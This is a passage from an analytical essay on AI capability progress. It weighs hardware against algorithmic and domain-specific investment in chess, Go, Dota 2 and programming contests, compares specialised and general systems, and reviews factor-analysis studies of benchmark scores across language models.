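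Grace estimated that hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess, though she called the evidence very noisy. One reason for the noise is that people tend to change hardware and software together. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at about the time a new version of Rybka took the lead, and the top rating jumped. Grace could tell that both changes had contributed only because two other lists, which hadn't changed their hardware, recorded a smaller jump.

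Her other domains included Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Overall, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of the combined gains. She warned that some of these domains may overstate algorithmic progress. For example, people had singled out the physics simulations after software had already sped them up.

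Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave a much higher estimate for chess. In their data from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

That doesn't mean hardware produced 88% of the progress. If hardware and software had improved in step and each contributed half of the rise, ratings would have followed computing power perfectly, and computing power would "explain" 100% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra computing power.

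Thompson and colleagues rely more on engineers' experiments than on statistics to argue that computing power caused the gains in chess. Deep Blue's developers, for instance, expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed when they planned their hardware. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, which would add about 28 points a year at that rate. Programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, so hardware would account for about three-quarters of the progress. Even this share is probably too high, because Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examined per second, which faster search code can increase without any change in hardware.

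A cleaner method is to keep the software fixed and change only the hardware. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) did this with versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer in 2021 was about eight times as fast as one in 2013. The old version gained 189 points when run eight times as fast, which closed 30% of its gap to the new version according to the developers' own tests and 50% according to an independent rating list. Hippke tested only very short games, and eight years is a small part of the history of computer chess. I still trust this range more than the 88%, because the experiment varied one thing at a time.

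Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had asked for this experiment, pointed out in advance that even it has a flaw, because programmers write software for the computers they have. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) therefore divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. In an invented example, a modern program might need only 1% of an old computer's power to beat an old program there, while the old program might need 10,000 times a modern computer's power to compete with the modern program on a modern computer. The modern software is then either 100 or 10,000 times as efficient, depending on which computer is used for the comparison. Subtracting the contribution of hardware from total progress therefore can't completely isolate the contribution of software.

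### Deep Blue's special chips

IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to build a chess computer, and other IBM computer scientists joined them, according to IBM's history of Deep Blue. By 1997 the machine had 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 chips that could only search chess positions. In their 2002 paper on Deep Blue, Campbell and colleagues attribute its success to these chips, a parallel design, extended search along promising lines, a complex formula for evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games. Nearly everything on that list except the parallel design was work on chess.

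Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that anyone willing to pay could have built a machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue, since at least one computer of the same type already had more than 4,000 processors. At the team's planning rate of 200 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, that would have been worth 400 points, about as much as chess programs normally gained in ten years. The real gain would have been smaller, because extra speed helps strong programs less. Still, the date of a milestone clearly depends partly on how much its developers are willing to spend.

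Chess programs on ordinary PCs reached Kasparov's level around 2006, according to Hippke, so IBM's supercomputer seems to have brought the milestone forward by about nine years. Those PC programs also came from decades of work on chess, so the nine-year gap reflects IBM's extra investment. We can't infer from it when a system that nobody had designed for chess would have beaten Kasparov.

With better software, the supercomputer would have been unnecessary. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997. His earlier estimate, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), was 1994, but he revised it after using better measurements of old processors. Thompson and colleagues repeat the 1994 date.

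Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computers that ran chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell as developers switched to cheaper machines.

### Brundage's analysis of AlphaGo

Brundage drew on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo, which ran the same algorithms on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), and had an Elo rating of about 2200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and rated well over 3000. The extra hardware alone had taken the program from human amateur to professional level. Going from 1 to 280 GPUs is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points, although the number of CPUs rose as well.

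Brundage thought this might mean that humans occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill in Go, even though Go programs took more than thirty years to cross it. He also extrapolated DeepMind's results from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes, which gave a rating of roughly 3500, about Lee Sedol's level, without any improvement in the algorithms. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, but DeepMind had improved the program by then, so the result doesn't test his projection.

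AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs also shrinks after accounting for hardware. Its smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two leading programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. The rival teams were much smaller. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which improved by two or three ranks within a few months as they added neural networks and search. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 was closer in size to the teams behind Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.

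DeepMind trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games from an online Go server. It also gave the search some hand-crafted features, which supplied Go knowledge that the program didn't have to learn. At the time nobody knew how strong AlphaGo would have been without the human games.

Brundage argues that comparisons should adjust for resources, because the largest version of AlphaGo shows what a dozen or more leading researchers can do with a huge cluster of computers, while a program like Crazy Stone shows what a small team can do with a modest one. Putting both on the same chart makes a change in spending look like a sudden advance in AI. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend in Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. But progress slowed after his forecast, and without DeepMind he might have missed by more. Brundage guessed that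 AlphaGo came perhaps a few years ahead of the trend.

He did not think hardware explained everything. Even with its tree search switched off, AlphaGo outperformed every existing Go program that used tree search. This is the strongest evidence in his analysis for a real advance in method, since the networks were choosing good moves without looking ahead.

Hassabis considered AlphaGo's techniques general-purpose, and most of these accounts are compatible with that view, but Brundage replied that people who knew Go well had shaped the result. David Silver and Aja Huang had long experience with computer Go, and the team chose its networks and the order of its training stages for Go.

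Removing the Go-specific ingredients shows whether they were necessary. Hassabis had said that DeepMind intended to try training without human games, and it did so with AlphaGo Zero. Thompson and colleagues give the program's rating as 5135, against 3800 for the best human. AlphaZero and MuZero then took the same approach to other games. Brundage had been right to count the human games as an input, but DeepMind turned out not to need them, so a list of what a team used can overstate how much of it was necessary.

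In longer records, new methods could also explain more of the progress in Go than in chess. In 104 observations of Go since 1990, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation. Part of the rest came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that evaluates a move by playing out many simulated games from it. Computer costs peaked in 2008, when the developers of the Go program MoGo combined the new method with supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo.

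A reader of Christiano's post described how hard it has become to separate the contributions of hardware and software. The open-source Go program KataGo, running on a single processor core and simulating one continuation per move, has a rating of about 2300, which older programs cannot reach even on large clusters. Its strength comes from trained neural networks, and the reader argued that only modern hardware made such training practical. Most of the computation now happens during training, in the months before a match, so comparing the machines used in the match leaves it out.

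### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five defend bases on a large map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take 50. A computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second would have needed about 770 days to do that much. Training took 180 days spread over ten months. The network was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long.

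Berner and colleagues name scale as the key to their Dota 2 system's success. They ran existing reinforcement learning techniques on thousands of GPUs. OpenAI used the same training platform for robotic manipulation, so neither the learning algorithm nor the software around it was specific to Dota 2.

Much of the other work was specific to the game. Team members who knew Dota 2 decided which events should earn the system points during training. Hand-written scripts chose the order in which characters bought items. The system could play only 17 of the 117 characters, and matches left out items that let a player control several units at once. Valve, the game's publisher, kept changing the rules, while OpenAI kept changing its code. About every two weeks, the team transferred the trained network into a modified version, because starting again each time would have cost too much. One of these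 changes came eight days before the match with the champions.

OpenAI Five is therefore a clear case of a general method with an enormous domain-specific bill.

AlphaStar probably took about as much compute to train as OpenAI Five. In their paper on OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues write that other work from the same months, including a StarCraft system, had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of their own.

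### Difficulty or attention

The order in which AI mastered these games may reflect their difficulty. Berner and colleagues give rough measures of how long each game lasts and how many options a player has at each step.

| Game | Steps in a game | Options at each step | AI beats a top champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 35 | 1997 |
| Go | 150 | 250 | 2016 |
| Dota 2 | 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | 2019 |

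The number of possible games is a poor guide to difficulty for a system that learns which few options are worth considering. Multiplying the options at every step gives about 10^123 possible games of chess, 10^360 of Go and at least 10^78,000 of Dota 2. The AI milestones in these games came in the same order, but the time between them doesn't track the increase in possible games. The exponent triples from chess to Go, and the Go milestone came 19 years after the chess one. The exponent then grows about two-hundredfold from Go to Dota 2, but the Dota 2 milestone came only three years later. Work on computer Go began around 1970, whereas Dota 2 didn't exist until 2013.

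When a milestone was reached depended partly on how much attention the game attracted, not only on how difficult it was. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Deep Blue's win seemed so significant because many people associated chess with intelligence in general. A company that wanted to impress the public therefore had good reason to choose chess. For decades, small teams with modest computers worked on Go. About a year before AlphaGo, experts on AI in games broadly agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress, and DeepMind, which Google owned, then made one. OpenAI funded work on Dota 2 within a few years of the methods becoming available.

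But attention alone would not have beaten a Go champion in 1997. By a rough conversion that Thompson and colleagues use, AlphaGo had 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. A factor of about 100 came from better chips, and 75 from using more of them. IBM could have bought more chips in 1997, but chips as good as AlphaGo's did not exist yet. The largest machine that Hsu described would still have had far less computing power than AlphaGo, and it would have lacked Monte Carlo tree search and modern neural networks.

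I think the difficulty of each game and the price of computing determined when anyone could first afford to win it, and how soon after that someone did depended on how much attention the game received. The nine years between Deep Blue and an equally strong home computer suggest how large the effect of attention can be. Three games are too few to test this properly, particularly as all three eventually attracted large budgets and few records exist of neglected games.

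As with crossing times, the best records come from domains where progress was slow. A commenter on Christiano's post raised this objection to using chess, and chess-based estimates of the share of progress due to hardware may indeed be a poor guide to domains where progress came mostly from one new idea.

### What a count of inputs leaves out

The large amount of compute, data and effort behind a result doesn't show that the method was narrow. OpenAI Five would have needed about as much of each if its developers had invented a learning algorithm that worked only for Dota 2.

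Effort is also much harder to measure than hardware. Grace pointed out that even when one person runs a chess project, outsiders don't know how many hours it took or how many of the ideas came from other programmers. Houdini's developer, whose chess program was top-rated in 2013, said that techniques that once took ages to collect were now available online in seconds. He credited two open-source programs with much of Houdini's strength, so his own working hours would be a tiny fraction of the effort behind it.

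Developers often don't publish even the hardware figures. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a series of protein-folding prediction contests and could work out the computing power behind only five systems. Computing power explained 87% of the variation in accuracy among those five, but a line through five points is weak evidence.

The cost of training a general system is shared across domains, which makes it hard to measure the investment in any one of them. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that passes human benchmarks in forty domains. Dividing the cost equally gives $25 million per domain, but leaving one domain out might have saved almost nothing. The relevant measure is the extra cost of adding a domain, such as the price of practice environments built for coding, and this can't be calculated from the total.

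For the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, there appears to be no reliable public estimate of even the total computation used in training. Brundage could discount AlphaGo's success for the hardware behind it because DeepMind had published the system's processor counts and its results on smaller hardware. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet make the same adjustment for Astra's scores in mathematics or on ARC-AGI-3.

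## Specialised and general systems compared on the same task

Anyone can compare a general system's score with that of a system built for the same task, even when developers keep the general system's costs secret. Both are tested on the same benchmark, so the comparison doesn't require an estimate of its difficulty. If a system earns a gold-medal score in a programming contest without being tailored to such contests, then that score no longer requires tailoring, even if earlier systems needed it.

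A general system's failure at a task is weaker evidence than its success, because its successor may pass a year later. Success is also limited evidence, because a tailored version of the same system might have done better still. Developers can tailor a program by writing knowledge of the task into it, devising a special procedure for using it in a contest, or training it on data from that one domain. A program with no built-in knowledge of chess may therefore still be tailored to chess, if all its strength comes from training on the game.

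### One method, but a network for each game

The strongest chess programs of 2016 worked much as Deep Blue had. Stockfish, that year's computer champion, scored positions using hand-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched about 70 million positions a second. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced these features with a neural network and gave it no knowledge of a game except the rules.

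AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing itself. For each position, its network gave every move a probability and estimated the final result. A tree search used these numbers to look ahead and find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the game's actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

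AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, and the champion program Elmo at shogi, or Japanese chess, after less than two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at once. The two sides in each match also used different kinds of hardware, so the results compare hardware as well as methods.

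In Go, the general system AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, which was slightly more specialised. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to get eight training examples from every position. AlphaZero did not use it, even in Go, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. But the AlphaGo Zero it played had trained for only three days, far less than the version DeepMind trained in its original project.

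*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. Its generality was in the method. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained "a separate instance" for each game. The network that had mastered chess contributed nothing to the one that learned shogi, although the two games are related. Each new game needed very little new engineering but another full training run.

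AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which learned a substitute for all three uses. It received a list of legal moves only for the position actually on the board. Inside the search, a network predicted what mattered for planning: the reward, the likely moves and the eventual result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and outscored the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games.

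Learning the rules from experience removes one of the last pieces of human knowledge from the program and lets the method work where nobody can write the rules down. MuZero was a general method rather than a general system, because its network for Go took in board positions, its network for Atari took in 32 frames of video, and neither could process the other's input. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tailored the method slightly for chess, giving the network the last 100 positions instead of the last 8 so that it could predict draws correctly. They did not apply the method to games with hidden information, such as poker.

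### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all using the same weights. Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data, from words to joint movements, into one long sequence of numbers and trained the network to predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word.

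Gato was a general system by the definition used here, but it was mostly worse than specialists. It exceeded half of the expert score on over 450 of its 604 control tasks. The expert was usually a program trained for that task alone. Gato reached average human scores on 23 Atari games, while a version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. Gato scored 75% on the hardest level of a test of following written instructions, while two earlier systems trained only on that level had scored 77% and 90%.

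Gato also depended on the specialist programs it was compared with. Its game and control data came largely from recordings of such programs, and it learned by imitating their better attempts. Reed and colleagues kept the network small, at 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could control a robot in real time. They predicted that larger networks would do better, and noted that general models had tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". Gato's scores are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that in 2022 one set of weights could cover hundreds of tasks, but performed considerably worse on each than a specialist.

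### OpenAI at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. Both systems descend from o1, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers.

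For the contest, OpenAI built a specialised version called o1-ioi. The company continued o1's training with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and then designed a procedure for taking part:

- Engineers split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each.
- The model also wrote test inputs. Programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into one group.
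- A formula ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and the number of failed tests. OpenAI tuned its weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
- The system submitted the top-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtask and taking the subtasks in turn.

o1-ioi competed under the same conditions as the students and scored 213 points out of 600, better than about half of them but below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. If OpenAI had submitted 50 of the candidate programs at random, the average score would have been 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just enough for gold. It could often write a correct program but could not reliably identify which one was correct.

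OpenAI later tried a version of its next model, o3, on the same six problems, without the subtasks, groups or ranking formula. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold and within the ordinary limit of 50 submissions. It had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

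A thousand programs per problem is less than a tenth of what o1-ioi produced, but the number of programs doesn't establish how much computation o3 used. OpenAI did not publish the computation behind each answer, and a model that reasons for longer uses more on every attempt. OpenAI also trained o3 with far more computation than o1. The o1-ioi result comes from the live contest, whereas OpenAI tested o3 itself afterwards. OpenAI reports that o3's training data ended before the contest and that a search of the data found none of the problems.

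The results on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, separate the factors more clearly. OpenAI simulated the site's contests and calculated the ratings its systems would have earned.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93rd |
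| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full contest procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, without the contest procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

Tailoring o1 to contests raised its rating by 541 points, and three-quarters of that gain came from a hand-built procedure. The next model, which did not use the procedure, was rated 1,051 points above o1 and 510 points above the tailored version.

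A fairer test of whether tailoring still helps would give o3 the same contest procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports no such result. o3 scored high enough for gold at the IOI without the procedure, but it might have scored higher with it.

Weaker models can still gain a great deal from hand-built procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. This is close to the design that OpenAI no longer needed with o3. A team with a weaker general model can therefore reach the same milestone by doing more domain-specific work, as the mixed case of the threshold model predicts.

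### Chess, where specialists still win

Chess has so far produced the opposite result. In late 2025, *LLM CHESS* found that only one of the language models it rated, o3 on its low reasoning setting, played better than the average chess.com user. That user's Elo rating is 611, well below the 800 that AI Impacts used for a beginner, though the rating scales may differ.

General models have improved a lot since. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated the ratings of several models on the scale of another chess website, Lichess, by having each play 32 games against chess engines of varying strength. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale. The paper did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the best general model of October 2026 may be stronger than either.

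Stockfish is much stronger at chess than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is about 530 points below the median grandmaster. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor the essay describes a match between a general model and full-strength Stockfish, so the gap can only be estimated from separate ratings. Ignoring differences between rating scales, it is over 1,300 points, even before adding the distance between the median grandmaster and the best human. At that distance, the Elo formula gives the weaker side less than one point in a thousand games.

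Some general models still have trouble with the rules of chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament among leading models as of February 2026. Each model was given the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. The best Gemini models needed a retry less than once in five games. The weakest models often needed more than ten in a single game, mostly in the later stages, when memorised openings no longer helped. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

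The tournament barred outside tools. Without that rule, a general system that can run software could have used Stockfish, a free chess engine, to choose its moves. It would then have played superhuman chess without being any better at chess itself. That would satisfy a person who wants good moves, but it would show only that the system can use a tool that specialists built.

Specialised language models can also outperform general ones. Bhaskar and colleagues built a chess model called QUEEN with about 4 billion parameters, which they describe as a thousand times smaller than the leading general models. It combines a small language model with part of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that was already close to superhuman at chess. In seven rounds of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into an explanation of the original position, and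 learned from that explanation. Stockfish helped to filter out mistakes. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a general system, nonetheless wrote the explanations from which QUEEN first learned to explain its moves. Although QUEEN plays better moves, Sol still described ideas such as forks and pins more accurately, scoring 3.61 out of 5 to QUEEN's 2.76. Sol was also the judge and could have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in QUEEN too.

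### A specialist's blind spots

Stockfish is far better than any human at winning chess games, but it judges some positions worse than people do. The essay on Stockfish describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through, while Black can safely move the king back and forth indefinitely. Chess players call this a fortress, and even a beginner can see that this one is a draw. Stockfish rates White as winning until its search gets close enough to the draw that the rules impose after fifty moves without progress. The author also claims to have once found such a draw in an ordinary puzzle before the engine did, and says that Leela Chess Zero does no better on these positions.

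A commenter gives a convincing explanation of why Stockfish does not handle fortresses. Its developers test every change by having versions of the program play each other, and keep only changes that hold up in those games. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks a slightly weaker version that handles them would be fairly easy to make. The essayist replies that the problem is more fundamental, because people can see the point of some very long forced sequences as a whole, while an engine searches the branches without finding it.

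Developers optimised the specialised chess systems to beat strong opponents, and the systems did. But a domain such as chess includes more than its benchmark measures. Similarly, a general system that scores highly in a programming contest may not be good at every kind of programming.

### The bitter lesson and the case for specialisation

The board-game results are a standard example of what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the bitter lesson in a 2019 essay. He observed that general methods which improve with more computation tend, in the long run, to beat methods based on human understanding of a domain. The lesson was bitter because researchers had spent years on knowledge that turned out not to be needed. Statistical models trained on large numbers of recordings beat hand-written rules for speech recognition, and neural networks that learned their own ways of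 finding edges in photographs beat hand-designed ones.

Sutton counted Deep Blue as an example of the bitter lesson because it won through large-scale search, whereas earlier programs had tried harder to imitate a grandmaster's understanding. But Deep Blue was a narrow tool, and so was AlphaZero's chess network. The bitter lesson is about how to build a system and doesn't address how many tasks one system should cover. It could be entirely true even if every AI system were a narrow tool trained with the same method.

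In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should aim for such specialists, with separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. They accept the bitter lesson, but distinguish people's knowledge of a domain from a system's focus on it. As computation grows, they write, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

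Goldfeder and colleagues argue from both theory and evidence. In theory, no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, a result called the "no free lunch" theorem. An algorithm does well because its assumptions suit the problem. Tasks can also compete for a system's limited capacity during training, so that learning one makes it worse at another. The main empirical example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, whose accuracy came from training and design for that one task. They add that many AI milestones reflect intense work on a single domain rather than broad competence, a view close to the investment explanation.

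The theorem supports less than it may seem to, because it covers all possible problems and most of those have no learnable pattern. The problems people care about are a tiny and unusual selection, and many of them share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that training on several related tasks together can help. The dispute therefore depends on how much useful tasks have in common, which the theorem does not show.

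The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it assumes a fixed budget. If two teams have the same computers and one works only on chess, that team should build the better chess program, and QUEEN shows how large the advantage can be. But the developers of a general system can pool resources they would otherwise have spread over many separate tools, so their system can perform better even if it uses each dollar less efficiently. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle which approach is better, because it shows that a specialised system could solve the problem but not whether a general one could have.

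Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction is also difficult to refute by comparing scores alone. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of its network. If a general system did beat the specialist, they could say that it had become a collection of specialists inside, which may turn out to be a good description.

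Some researchers would rather judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks than by how many it can already do. AlphaZero did well by that standard because it learned each game in hours, but it needed thousands of chips, and learning one game did not help it learn the next.

### Targeted training

When a general system wins, the comparison shows that nobody had to build a strategy for the task by hand, but developers may still have prepared the system for it. They can train a model on enormous numbers of programming problems even if it also writes letters and answers questions about history. Outsiders can't tell its success from that of a model whose programming skill came from general reasoning.

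| System | What people built in for the task | Training aimed at the task | One model for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | All of it | No |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the current position | All of it | No |
| Gato | Almost nothing | Recordings from each task | Yes |
| o1-ioi | The contest procedure | Extra coding training on top of o1's | Not reported |
| o3 | A rule for choosing 50 programs | Amount unpublished | Yes |

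In the threshold model, hand-built strategy and targeted training both count as domain-specific investment, S_d. Comparing o1-ioi with o3 removes most of the strategy, but the amount of targeted training is unknown. OpenAI reports that extra coding training alone raised o1's Codeforces rating by 134 points, a small part of the gap between o1 and o3. However, o1 had already received an unknown amount of coding practice, including in running and testing its own programs.

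*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a language model that scored 130 points on the 2025 olympiad before targeted training. Training on worked solutions to contest problems, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded programs that ran correctly, raised its score by 161 points to 291. Five rounds of revising its answers added another 177 points, for a total of 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3 and within the official limit of 50 submissions. Someone who saw only the trained model's answers could mistake the 161-point gain from training for general ability.

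General models are not as strong at chess as at competitive programming, even though a computer can check the result of a chess game as easily as it can check a program. An early version of o3 outperformed 99.8% of competitors on Codeforces, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much later model, is still well below the median grandmaster at chess. This suggests that general reasoning alone is not enough to make a model similarly strong at both.

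*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) suggests that the architecture of language models can support very strong chess, which counts against the explanation that these models are badly suited to the game. It reports that a model with the same architecture as Meta's Llama language models, trained on chess, reached an estimated rating of 2630, higher than about 90% of grandmasters. The rating comes from games against weaker versions of Stockfish and isn't directly comparable with the Lichess figures.

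A simpler explanation is that developers work hard on programming, which their customers pay for, and have little reason to work on chess, for which a free superhuman program already exists. If so, even a general system's strengths and weaknesses partly reflect what its developers chose to work on. But general models have improved at chess. Only one of those rated in late 2025 beat the average online player, while all three that Bhaskar and colleagues rated in 2026 scored above 1800, though on a different scale. Unless developers trained them on chess without saying so, some of that progress came from improvements that weren't aimed at chess.

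## Whether scores in different domains rise together

If AI has a general capability that grows over time, gains that developers apparently didn't target, like those in chess, should be common. A model that scores higher than others in one domain should usually score higher in other domains too.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence, g, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI models' benchmark scores.

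### Principal components and factor analysis

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. With twelve benchmarks, the total variance is then 12.

A correlation measures how close the relationship between two columns of scores is to a straight line. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

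Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, which is called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance without correlating with the first, and so on. If all K benchmarks correlate with each other at the same positive value r, the first component weights them equally, and its share of the total variance is

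share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair among twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 54% of the variance in standardized scores. If the correlation is 0.79, it explains 81%. With two uncorrelated benchmarks it still explains 50%, so the percentage means little without the number of benchmarks.

Components only summarise the scores. Factor analysis goes further and assumes that a hidden factor produces part of each score, while the rest is peculiar to the benchmark:

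score of model i on benchmark j = λ_j × F_i + e_ij

F_i is the model's level on the factor, λ_j is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and e_ij is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. If a single factor produces everything the benchmarks have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If the actual correlations don't match these products, the researcher adds another factor.

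Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables the same size as the table of scores and keep only the factors larger than those in the random data. A looser method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does.

### One large factor

Studies find different numbers of factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 using Kaiser's rule and a second threshold. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 2024. Krakauer explains that they called it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

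Several later studies found one factor much larger than the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and parallel analysis supported keeping a single factor. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a much larger group of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and a set of short reasoning and language tasks.

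| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One dominant factor, about 66% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component, 79.4% of variance |

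The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Kearns's figure is a share of only the variance the tests have in common, and Zhu counts a model run at two reasoning settings as two test-takers. But in every study after the first, one dimension accounts for a large part of the differences between models.

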